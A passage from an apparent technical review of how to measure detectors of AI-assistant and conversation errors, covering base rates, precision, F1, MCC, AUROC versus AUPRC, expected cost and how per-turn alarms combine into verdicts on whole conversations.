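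Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with a neural network trained on classes of equal size. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of cases correctly, barely more than the 90% it would have scored by always choosing the larger class. The correction raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

The gain comes entirely from a better decision threshold. The correction changes every score but keeps their order, so it can't improve precision at a given recall, as Pinelo and colleagues point out. An operator who would otherwise have found a suitable threshold by trial gains nothing from it. Pinelo and colleagues also found that training on a more realistic ratio reduced precision by 2.6 percentage points at 80% recall. Showing the model a wider variety of images without waves raised precision by 4.5 points.

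ToolCritic was also trained on equal numbers of faulty and clean examples, but it outputs a written verdict instead of a score. Such a detector can still provide a score. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, use the probability that a monitoring model assigns to the word "true" in its verdict. The correction would work on such a score only to the extent that it is well calibrated, and a language model's word probabilities may not be.

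### Does the base rate distort precision?

Hamad and colleagues say that it is no surprise for precision (80%) to lag behind recall (90%), because their rolled-out test has far more error-free items than errors. With equal numbers of each, precision would have been 98%. This does not mean that the base rate distorts precision, or that the balanced figure is closer to the detector's true quality.

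The other view is that precision correctly describes how a detector performs on one particular stream. If one turn in a thousand contains an error, an operator who reads 182 alarms will find about nine real errors, which is a precision of 5%. The 98% precision from a balanced test doesn't describe this work, because no operator will monitor a balanced stream. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, take this view and call precision a property of the pool of items on which the detector runs.

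The second view is right about what precision measures. The complaint about distortion is fair only when someone uses precision to grade the detector itself, for instance by ranking two detectors tested at different base rates. A detector with 80% precision on one test may be better than one with 90% on another. Recall and the false positive rate are a better basis for that comparison, and the formula then gives the precision for any stream.

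ToolCritic's 80% is likewise correct for a stream in which about 7% of replies are faulty. For an operator whose stream has a different share of faulty replies, the two underlying rates are the useful part of the result.

### Carrying the two rates to another stream

Using the formula this way assumes that R and F stay the same when the detector moves to a new stream. Saerens and colleagues similarly assume, for their correction, that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of the classes change. For an assistant, its mistakes must be as easy to spot as those in the test, and its correct replies must be no more likely to be mistaken for errors.

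Huang and colleagues checked the formula against real data. Their detector is a rule that identifies economic announcements from sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures. They ran it on three groups of dates and compared its alarms with the official announcement calendars. Announcements took place on 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates in the three groups, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively. For the third group, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, while averaging the precision of the first two groups would have predicted 95.5%.

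That success depended on using each group's own recall. Calculated from the counts, R was 90% in the first group and about 66% in the third. Using 90% for the third group would have given a prediction of about 23%, still far closer to the true value than 95.5%. The false positive rate was calculated from the detector's rule. It could not be measured in the first group, because every date there had an announcement and so no false alarm was possible.

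Results were less favourable for the wave-detection service. An improved model had a precision of 99.6% on balanced data. At a base rate of 5%, the odds formula predicts a precision of about 93%, close to the 92.7% measured in a test at that rate. In live use, precision was 79.4% and recall was 66.9%, although Pinelo and colleagues had chosen the threshold to keep recall at 80% or more. They conclude that the model was worse at distinguishing the two kinds of image in the live stream, which no adjustment for the base rate could have predicted.

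Medical tests show similar shifts in sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an examination of 23 meta-analyses, one in three of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the condition was. Specificity tended to be lower where the condition was more common. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, however, advises readers to treat both measures as stable for practical purposes. If detectors of assistant errors also had lower false positive rates in streams with few errors, the formula would somewhat underestimate their precision there.

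Precision also depends on the kind of error-free items in the test set. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of a harder set of harmless ones. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all from the harder set. When the researchers hid all the tool names that were in the detector's training data, its false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

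For AI assistants, a change in the base rate will often come with a change in recall or the false positive rate. A stream may have few errors because the assistant is better, and the remaining errors may be subtle. The table's 34% precision at a base rate of 1% would fall to 26% if recall dropped to 60%, to 21% if the false positive rate doubled, and to 15% if both happened.

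## Choosing a measure when errors are rare

Researchers often want a single number, rather than both recall and the false positive rate, to rank detectors or pick a threshold. The next table gives six common measures for the detector in the worked example, which flags 90% of faulty replies (R) and 1.73% of correct ones (F). P is precision, π is the base rate and q is the share of all turns that the detector flags.

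| Measure | Formula | π = 50% | 7.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| F0.5 | 1.25PR / (0.25P + R) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| F2 | 5PR / (4P + R) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Matthews correlation | (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Balanced accuracy | (R + 1 − F) / 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| False alarms per 1,000 turns | 1,000 × (1 − π)F | 8.7 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

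### F1 and F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. In counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so false alarms (FP) and missed errors (FN) have equal weight and true negatives have none. As errors get rarer, false alarms outnumber both true positives and missed errors, and F1 falls towards zero along with precision.

An F1 score means little without the score of a trivial detector on the same data. A detector that flags every turn has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.67 at a base rate of 50% and 0.02 at 1%. An F1 of 0.50 is therefore worse than flagging every turn on a balanced test, but much better than doing so when one turn in a hundred is faulty.

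A detector's F1 can be lower than the F1 from simply flagging every turn. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) tests a detector that checks every system turn for dialogue breakdowns, the points at which a conversation becomes hard to continue. Its best F1 is 0.764 on English data and 0.832 on Japanese data. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 65% of the English turns were breakdowns. At that rate, flagging every turn gives an F1 of 0.79, which is higher than the detector's. On the Japanese data, the implied base rate is about 47%, and flagging every turn gives an F1 of 0.64, well below the detector's.

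F-beta lets the researcher weight the two kinds of mistake differently:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

In an Fβ score, a missed error weighs β² times as much as a false alarm, so it weighs a quarter as much in F0.5 and four times as much in F2. Umair and de Ruiter chose F0.5 for their word-by-word test because a false alarm could make a speaking system interrupt its user, while a miss only delays the reply. Flagging every prefix in their data would give an F0.5 of about 0.19. Only four of the 24 combinations of language model and prompt they tried scored higher than that, while their own method averaged 0.545.

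They also calculate each measure separately for every recording and then average the results, so that recordings with many positives don't dominate. This averaging would fail on a rolled-out test like ToolCritic's, because recall is undefined for a dialogue without errors, and a single false alarm would set its F1 to zero.

F1 and F-beta are useful for comparing detectors on the same test set, provided β roughly matches the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms. They can't rank detectors scored on test sets with different base rates.

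### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct replies that the detector doesn't flag. It doesn't change with the base rate. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing, whereas flagging nothing earns a high plain accuracy when errors are rare.

Balanced accuracy weights mistakes in a way that few operators would choose. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 correct replies for each faulty one, so one missed error lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms do. If the example detector raised a tenth as many false alarms, its balanced accuracy would rise from 94.1% to 94.9%, while its precision at that base rate would rise from 34% to 84%. Balanced accuracy is reasonable for a rough comparison across test sets with different base rates, but it is a poor guide to how often an alarm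 is correct.

Matthews correlation (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between alarms and errors, with both coded as 0 or 1. In counts, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose alarms have nothing to do with errors. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a small example with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. When the test changes from 10 positives and 10 negatives to 5 and 15, precision falls from 0.60 to 0.33 but MCC only from 0.20 to 0.17. (Anyone copying their list of formulas should replace the 1.5 in F0.5 with 1.25, since a perfect detector would otherwise score 1.2.)

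When errors and false alarms are both rare, MCC is close to √(PR), the geometric mean of precision and recall. It then tells you much the same thing as F1, though it falls more slowly as precision drops. MCC has the advantage at high base rates, where a detector can get a high F1, but not a high MCC, just by flagging nearly everything.

### AUROC and AUPRC

All the measures so far describe performance at one threshold. If a detector gives scores, a researcher can instead plot its performance at every threshold and report the area under the curve. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it is called AUROC. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is called AUPRC.

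AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / q(t).

Here the threshold t is set to the score of each faulty reply in turn, F(t) is the false positive rate at that threshold, and q(t) is the share of all replies that score above it. The second formula is the average precision over those thresholds.

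The formula for AUROC does not include the base rate, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set. AUPRC depends on the base rate, π, because precision does. Random scores have a precision of π at every threshold, so their AUPRC is also π, which is 0.50 on a balanced test and 0.01 when one reply in a hundred is faulty.

AUPRC values from sets with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable. Saito and Rehmsmeier ran five gene-finding programs on two test sets, one with 6.9% positives and one with 0.8%. One of the programs, MiRFinder, had an AUPRC of 0.945 on the first set and 0.106 on the second. Part of the fall comes from the lower base rate, but the second set was also harder, as the fall in AUROC from 0.992 to 0.772 shows. The AUPRC of 0.106 is still 13 times the value for random scores.

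Detectors tested at different base rates can still be compared fairly if the researchers publish the whole curve for each. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* shows how to use a detector's true and false positive rates to predict its precision–recall curve at a different ratio of positives to negatives. Readers can then redraw both curves at the same base rate and compare the areas under them.

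### The dispute over AUPRC

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that, on a given test set, one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision–recall curve is too. Both kinds of curve plot the same counts of hits and false alarms in different coordinates. The areas under them can rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. Many researchers cite the paper for the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare, but it doesn't prove that claim.

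When they do cross, the disagreement can be large. Davis and Goadrich construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Ranking I puts more than half of the positives at the very top and ranks the rest poorly. A reviewer with time to check only a dozen items would want ranking I, even though ranking II has the higher AUROC.

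They also warn against connecting distant points on a precision–recall curve with straight lines. In one example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, this mistake inflates the area under the curve from 0.031 to 0.50.

Saito and Rehmsmeier favor the precision–recall curve because readers can misjudge a detector from its ROC curve when positives are rare. They simulated detectors on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At 50% recall, one detector raised 160 false alarms in the balanced test and 1,600 in the other, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. Its ROC curve was identical in both tests, and a reader could easily take it for a good detector in either.

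A second simulated detector had the same AUROC, 0.8, but ranked more of the positives near the top. In the test with 10,000 negatives, the simulated score distributions imply a precision at 20% recall of about 93% for the second detector and 27% for the first. AUROC alone does not show this difference, which matters most to an operator who can handle only a few alarms.

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, accept the focus on precision and recall but object to using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as a summary. AUPRC takes the arithmetic mean of precision values, while F-beta combines precision and recall on a harmonic scale. At 50% recall, for example, raising precision from 10% to 20% adds as much to the area as raising it from 80% to 90%, but the first change lifts F1 from 0.17 to 0.29 and the second only from 0.62 to 0.64. In their experiments, AUPRC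 could easily favour models with a lower expected F1. They propose a rescaled curve whose area corresponds to expected F1. Their objection is strongest for someone who intends to judge the detector by F1.

McDermott and colleagues dispute this belief. They define a ranking mistake as a faulty reply ranked directly below a correct one, and ask how much each area increases when the two swap places. For example, 1,000 replies might include two faulty ones, at ranks 2 and 501.

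| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.7495 | 0.252 |
| Faulty reply moves from rank 2 to 1 | 0.7500 | 0.502 |
| Faulty reply moves from rank 501 to 500 | 0.7500 | 0.252 |

Both swaps raise AUROC by the same small amount, but AUPRC doubles after the swap at the top and barely changes after the swap in the middle. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, at any base rate. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which part of the ranking matters, not on whether positives are rare. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, or when misses are the more serious mistake, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious mistake and fairness between groups is not a concern.

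The fairness problem arises when a stream mixes groups with different base rates. McDermott and colleagues prove that, if scores are well calibrated and the gap between base rates is large, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the group with more positives. For an assistant that serves two products, choosing detectors by AUPRC could therefore improve detection on the more error-prone product while neglecting the other. The effect was clear in simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, but mild and sometimes absent on four real datasets with smaller gaps.

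They also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeat the claim about imbalance. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. Papers most often misattribute the claim to Davis and Goadrich, who preferred the precision-recall curve for skewed data but never said that the area under it was the better basis for ranking models.

The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC curve makes it hard to see how many alarms will be false, which matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector. McDermott and colleagues are also right that this doesn't justify using AUPRC to choose between two detectors. For detectors of assistant errors, AUPRC will often be more useful than the area under the ROC curve, because an operator with limited time acts only on the highest scores.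 Since this advantage comes from the limited time, an operator who knows the limit can measure recall at that limit directly.

### ProcessBench's score

*ProcessBench*, the benchmark of step-by-step mathematical solutions, has a summary score that does not depend on the base rate. A model must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. If A₁ is its accuracy on faulty solutions and A₂ its accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

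score = 2A₁A₂ / (A₁ + A₂).

The benchmark calls this an F1 score, but its calculation doesn't use precision. Faulty solutions make up 52% of the easiest of the benchmark's four subsets and 76% of the hardest, but this difference doesn't directly affect the score. The score is meant to penalise both excessive criticism and overlooking errors, so a model gets zero if it rejects every solution or accepts every solution.

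The score can still rank the wrong detector first when errors are rare. The next table compares two models on the subset of grade-school problems and applies their accuracies to a hypothetical stream of 10,000 solutions, 100 of them faulty.

| Model | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Score | Errors located, of 100 | Correct solutions rejected, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
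| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 50.2% | 71.5% | 59.0 | 50 | about 2,820 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 33.8% | 99.0% | 50.4 | 34 | about 100 |

Skywork's model has the higher score, but it would find only 16 more errors and raise about 2,700 more false alarms. The 99.0% is based on only two rejections among 193 correct solutions, so the true difference could be somewhat smaller. The researchers had set the threshold of Skywork's model to maximise this score on these same problems, and a stricter threshold would have suited the imagined stream better. *ProcessBench* publishes both accuracies, which is enough to redo the calculation for any base rate.

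*MPBench* (2025), a later benchmark that includes images, cites *ProcessBench* as the model for its score but averages two real F1 scores, one for faulty steps and one for correct steps. This average does depend on the base rate. The example detector's score would fall from 0.94 on balanced data to 0.54 at a base rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a detector that never raises an alarm would get 0.50, because its F1 on correct steps is nearly perfect.

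### Measures for an operator with a budget

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the highest recall a detector can reach while that rate stays below a chosen limit. It doesn't change with the base rate, and it describes the part of the ROC curve where the detector will run. However, the limit must suit the stream's base rate. At the 5% limit that De Negri and colleagues give as an example, even a detector with perfect recall would have a precision of only 17% if 1% of turns were faulty. The formula for a target precision gives a better limit.

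The number of false alarms per 1,000 turns translates directly into workload and hardly changes with the base rate once errors are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator with 50,000 turns a day would get about 865 false alarms a day from the example detector. This measure needs to be reported with recall, because a detector that never flags anything produces no false alarms.

Expected cost combines both kinds of mistake and the base rate:

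cost per turn = π(1 − R) × cost of a missed error + (1 − π)F × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed error costs $10 and a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time. The sensitive detector is the one from the worked example. The strict detector catches only 60% of errors but flags just 0.1% of correct replies. These are the costs for 10,000 turns:

| | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost |
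|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate 10%** | | | |
| Sensitive detector | 100 | 156 | $1,156 |
| Strict detector | 400 | 9 | $4,009 |
| No detector | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| **Base rate 0.1%** | | | |
| Sensitive detector | 1 | 173 | $183 |
| Strict detector | 4 | 10 | $50 |
| No detector | 10 | 0 | $100 |

The sensitive detector costs less than a third as much as the strict one at a base rate of 10%, but more than three times as much at 0.1%. At the lower rate, the operator would save money by switching the sensitive detector off. The two detectors cost the same at a base rate of about 0.54%.

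The sensitive detector would have the higher balanced accuracy at both base rates. The detector with the higher F1 is the cheaper one in both cases, but only because of the prices used here. If a missed error cost $100, the sensitive detector would be cheaper even at a base rate of 0.1%, at $273 against $410 for the strict one, but its F1 would be 0.09 against 0.46.

Expected cost is the best measure when someone can say how bad a missed error and a false alarm each are, which is often the difficult part. Only the ratio between the two affects how detectors rank, so a rough estimate may be enough. A cost curve helps when even the ratio is uncertain, because it plots the expected cost for every combination of base rate and ratio. Saito and Rehmsmeier find it useful for this purpose but harder to understand than the other plots.

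### What a report should state

No summary measure replaces the quantities behind it. A reader who knows recall, the false positive rate and the base rate can calculate every single-threshold measure in this section. A report should also name the threshold and recompute precision for the base rate that the authors expect in use, or for several if they are unsure. For the worked example, the entries would be:

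| What to state | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Recall | 90% of faulty turns |
| False positive rate | 1.73% of correct turns |
| Base rate in the test | 7.1% of turns |
| Threshold | None, because the detector writes a verdict |
| Precision at expected base rates | 51% at 2%, 34% at 1%, 5% at 0.1% |

The base rate is essential when a report gives precision instead of the false positive rate, as Hamad and colleagues do. With a recall of 90% and a precision of 80%, the false positive rate is 1.73% if 7.1% of turns are faulty, but 22.5% if half are.

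## From alarms on turns to a verdict on the conversation

Many decisions concern a whole conversation. An operator may want to know which of yesterday's bookings to send to a human agent, or what share of this month's conversations went wrong. ToolCritic judges one reply at a time, so the operator needs a rule that combines nine verdicts into one. The usual choice is the any-alarm rule, which flags a conversation if the detector raises an alarm at any turn.

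The rule makes sense for rare errors, because one bad reply is enough to spoil a booking. But every correct reply can trigger a false alarm, and a long conversation has many correct replies.

### How false alarms add up

A clean dialogue escapes the any-alarm rule only if the detector stays silent at all K turns. With a false positive rate of F per turn, the chance of silence at one correct turn is 1 − F. If alarms are independent, meaning that an alarm at one turn makes an alarm at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of silence at every turn is (1 − F)^K. The rest get flagged:

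share of clean dialogues flagged = 1 − (1 − F)^K.

The next table uses the F of 1.73% from the worked example. The last column gives the highest F that would keep the share at or below 5%.

| Turns in the dialogue | Clean dialogues flagged | False alarms per clean dialogue | Highest F for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14.5% | 0.16 | 0.57% |
| 50 | 58% | 0.87 | 0.10% |
| 200 | 97% | 3.5 | 0.026% |

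A detector that wrongly flags one in 58 correct replies therefore flags about one in seven clean bus-booking conversations, and nearly every clean conversation of 200 turns. To meet the 5% limit at 200 turns, it would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 67.

### When alarms cluster

In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent. Consecutive prefixes share most of their text, so whatever triggered a false alarm at turn 6 is still there at turn 7. A detector may also handle one tool incorrectly and raise alarms in every dialogue that uses it.

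For the same F, clustering of false alarms lowers the share of clean dialogues that the rule flags, because a second false alarm in a dialogue doesn't change the verdict. Suppose all the false alarms fall in a tenth of clean dialogues, at a rate of 17.3% per turn in those dialogues. The rule then flags 8.2% of clean dialogues with nine turns and 10% of those with 50 or 200. At the extreme, the detector raises an alarm either at every turn of a clean dialogue or at none, and the rule flags 1.73% of clean dialogues whatever their length.

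The opposite extreme is a detector that never raises more than one false alarm per dialogue. It would flag 9 × 1.73%, or 15.6%, of nine-turn dialogues, only slightly more than if false alarms were independent. At 50 turns, it would flag 87% of dialogues, compared with 58% under independence.

The rate per turn therefore doesn't determine the rate per dialogue. A researcher who has run a detector on whole dialogues can count the clean ones that contain an alarm instead of using the formula. Hamad and colleagues give results only for single prefixes, so the dialogue-level figures below for their detector assume that alarms on different turns are independent.

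### One detector, three scores

Half of the 720 dialogues in the worked example were clean and had nine turns each, and the other half ended in an error at turn 5. There are at least three ways to score the same detector on them.

Roll-out scoring counts every prefix and gives the 324 hits and 81 false alarms. A researcher could instead run the detector once per dialogue, on the last prefix. It would still find 324 of the 360 errors, because each error is in the last turn of its dialogue. Each clean dialogue would be scored once instead of nine times, so there would be only about 6 false alarms (360 × 1.73%).

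The any-alarm rule flags about 52 of the 360 clean dialogues (360 × 14.5%). An error dialogue goes unflagged only if the detector raises no alarm at four correct turns and then misses the error, which has a probability of 0.9827⁴ × 0.1, or 9.3%. The rule therefore flags about 326 error dialogues.

| Scoring | Correct flags | False flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Precision if 1% of dialogues contain an error |
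|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prefix | 324 turns | 81 turns | 90% | 1.7% of turns | 80% | 5.5% |
| Last prefix only | 324 dialogues | 6 dialogues | 90% | 1.7% of dialogues | 98% | 34% |
| Any-alarm rule | 326 dialogues | 52 dialogues | 91% | 14.5% of dialogues | 86% | 5.9% |

The detector and its behaviour on any given prefix are the same in all three rows. Its precision could accurately be reported as either 98% or 80%.

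The 98% is the least useful of the three figures for an operator. It assumes the detector runs exactly once, at the turn where the error occurs, and only the researcher who cut the dialogue there knows which turn that is. An operator who checks every reply and acts on whole conversations will get the any-alarm figures. The 86% comes from a test set in which half the dialogues contain an error, and the result would be far worse at a realistic base rate. If only 1% of dialogues contain an error, about 94% of the flagged dialogues are clean.

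### Right conversation, wrong turn

Some of the 326 error dialogues count as caught for the wrong reason. Each has four correct replies before the error, and the chance of a false alarm on at least one of them is 6.7%, so in about 24 dialogues the first alarm comes before the error. In about 22 of these the detector also flags the error later, and in the other two it misses it. The any-alarm rule scores all 24 as true positives.

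This matters if someone acts on the first alarm. In the flawed bus booking, the error is at turn 2, so a reviewer who gets an alarm at turn 1 finds a reasonable question about the two cities and may mark the conversation as harmless before the error occurs. If a dialogue counts as caught only when the first alarm is correct, the detector catches 302 dialogues, and recall falls from 91% to 84% and precision from 86% to 80%.

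The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If the error comes at turn 50, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the first 49 turns is 57%, so a detector that never recognised a real error would still have a recall of 57% under the any-alarm rule. It would also flag 58% of clean 50-turn dialogues, so its flags would be no help in finding the errors, but recall alone would not show this. When the position of the error is known, as it is for planted errors, a researcher can avoid the problem by ignoring any alarm before the error.

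### Forecasting personal attacks

The fullest evidence on the any-alarm rule comes from Conversations Gone Awry, a task of forecasting personal attacks in online discussions. Each discussion has only one label, for whether it ended in an attack, so researchers must combine its forecasts into one verdict before scoring.

The discussions come from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles and from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. A Reddit discussion counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile. Researchers pair each derailed discussion with a civil one of similar length from the same page or post. This stops a model from succeeding just by recognising heated topics, but it also means that half of the discussions are derailed.

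In *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil use a model that gives a discussion a new score after every comment and predicts that it will derail if any score exceeds a threshold. An alarm counts as a true positive only if it comes before the attack that derails the discussion. On the Reddit data, their neural network, CRAFT, had a recall of 77.5% and a false positive rate of 50.7%, so it flagged about half of the civil discussions. They acknowledged that derailment is much rarer in practice than in their balanced data, and that this would call for a stricter threshold.

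Tran and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 13 models and a larger Reddit collection of 19,578 discussions. CRAFT came last, with an accuracy of 62.8%. The best was Gemma2 9B, an open language model from Google that they had fine-tuned for the task.

| Gemma2 9B on the Reddit discussions | |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% |
| Recall | 76.1% |
| False positive rate | 34.2% |
| Precision, with half of the discussions derailing | 69.1% |

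The likelihood ratio, 76.1 / 34.2, is only 2.2, compared with 52 for single turns in the worked example. If 5% of discussions derailed, precision would be about 10%. If 1% did, it would be about 2%: out of 10,000 discussions, the model would flag 76 of the 100 that derail and about 3,400 that stay civil. (The 5% and 1% are illustrations, not measured rates for Reddit.)

These figures somewhat underrate the model, because Tran and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise accuracy on balanced data. A moderator would choose a higher threshold, which would reduce false alarms but also lower recall. The published figures don't show how much precision would rise.

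The choice of threshold already mattered on the balanced data. Gemma2's accuracy was 67.4% with the default threshold of 0.5 and 71.0% with a tuned one. Tran and colleagues tuned 30 thresholds, five for each of the six best models, and 28 came out above 0.5, with an average of 0.65. They suspect the training method is responsible. The models train only on the state of each discussion just before its last comment, so their training data rarely includes heated moments that later calm down. The any-alarm rule probably contributes too, because a threshold that works for one forecast is too low when the highest of several decides the verdict.

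### Forecasts that change back

Under the any-alarm rule, a model can't take back an alarm. If it forecasts an attack after the second comment and changes its forecast after the third, the verdict is still "will derail". Tran and colleagues proposed a measure called forecast recovery to give credit for such changes. A recovery occurs when the model raises an alarm at some point but its last forecast is calm. The recovery is correct if the discussion stays civil and incorrect if it derails. With N discussions in the test,

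forecast recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / N.

Gemma2 recovered correctly in 8.4% of discussions and incorrectly in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8 percentage points. Mistral 7B, with almost the same accuracy, scored +2.9. Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B may therefore be better for tools that give people feedback while they write.

Forecast recovery also equals the accuracy of the last forecast minus the accuracy under the any-alarm rule, because the two verdicts differ only in discussions with a recovery. When the recovery is correct, the last forecast is right and the any-alarm rule is wrong. The reverse is true when the recovery is incorrect.

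From this we can work out how Gemma2 would have scored on the last prefix alone. Correct recoveries occur in 8.4% of all discussions, which is 16.8% of the civil ones, since half of the discussions are civil. Subtracting them lowers the false positive rate from 34.2% to 17.4%. The same calculation lowers recall from 76.1% to 62.9%. Using only the last forecast nearly halves the false positives but, unlike in the bus-booking test, also loses many true positives. A moderator couldn't use this method, because they don't know which comment will be the last before an attack.

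Forecast recovery has a weakness as a score for ranking models, because a model that raises more false alarms has more to recover from. CRAFT has the highest recovery of all 13 models, +4.9, but also the lowest accuracy and the highest false positive rate, 55.5%. The two accuracies are easier to interpret side by side. They are 62.8% and 67.7% for CRAFT, and 71.0% and 72.8% for Gemma2.

The comparison does reveal an effect of context that the any-alarm rule mostly hides. Tran and colleagues ran Gemma2 again but showed it only the newest comment each time. Its accuracy under the any-alarm rule fell by just 2.3 points, to 68.7%, but the accuracy of its last forecast fell from 72.8% to 64.0%, which brought its forecast recovery down to −4.7. The any-alarm rule probably hides the effect because an alarm on one hostile early comment decides the verdict, even if the model can no longer see that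 comment at the end.

ToolCritic's test has no direct equivalent of forecast recovery. The detector judges only the newest reply, so an alarm at turn 2 of the bus booking still stands if the detector raises none at turn 3.

### Waiting when a discussion may calm down

A live system has to rule out false alarms before it raises them. Kim and colleagues cite a user study of a forecasting tool in which 62% of users named false positives as a common problem. In May 2026 they published a remedy, which is to delay some alarms. They got the idea from watching people do the task.

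Nine student volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and chose after each comment whether to raise an alarm or see the next. They judged 84 different discussions over two rounds. In the second round, their false positive rate was 15.6%, less than half the model's, their recall was 55.6%, and their accuracy was about the same as the model's. They made only 90 judgements in that round, 45 of them on civil discussions, so the 15.6% rate represents seven false alarms.

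The model's estimate of the risk of an attack averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised alarms and 0.72 when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply using a higher threshold. They seemed to recognise which heated moments would pass. The model's estimate fell with the next comment after 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's own.

Kim and colleagues imitate this with simulated replies:

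1. Gemma2 estimates the risk of an attack after each comment, as before. If the risk is below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. If the risk is above the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next comments.
3. Gemma2 estimates the risk again after each simulated comment.
4. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back to the threshold or below, the system waits for the next real comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

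In one discussion of age gaps in relationships, a participant asked whether the previous speaker wanted to stop people from calling an actor creepy. The model estimated the risk at 0.65, high enough for an alarm. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system did not raise the alarm yet. The real reply was calm enough to lower the estimate to 0.50, and the discussion stayed civil.

Waiting can also make the system miss an attack it would otherwise have flagged. In another discussion, nine of the ten simulated replies were again calm, so the system waited. The risk did fall after the next comment, then rose again without reaching the threshold. The attack came next, and the system never raised an alarm.

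On the Reddit discussions as a whole, waiting reduced false positives and recall by about the same amount, which left accuracy unchanged:

| | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Waiting, based on simulated replies | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Waiting at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemma2 with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

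The last row is the most informative comparison. Kim and colleagues searched the test data for a threshold that would give Gemma2 the same false positive rate without simulation. With that threshold, Gemma2 reached a recall of 66.8%, so the simulated replies added 1.6 percentage points. They repeated the comparison with nine settings, from very patient to barely patient, and the gain in recall was between 0.6 and 2.5 points each time. The gain is probably real, since choosing the threshold on the test data favored the baseline. But raising the threshold achieves most of the fall in false positives without extra computation, while the simulation requires ten generated comments and ten more risk estimates at every heated moment.

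The method did worse on the Wikipedia discussions, where recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6% and the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%. (The published accuracy of 69.2% implies a false positive rate nearer 33%, so one of these figures may be wrong.) A higher threshold did at least as well, with a recall of 72.6% and a false positive rate of 33.5%. Kim and colleagues point out that this collection excludes discussions with rude comments before the final one. That leaves few heated moments from which a discussion could recover.

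None of these improvements would make the alarms reliable if attacks were rare:

| Reddit discussions | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 5% derail | Precision if 1% derail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2, any-alarm rule | 76.1% | 34.2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Gemma2, last forecast only | 62.9% | 17.4% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Gemma2 with waiting | 68.4% | 26.7% | 12% | 2.5% |
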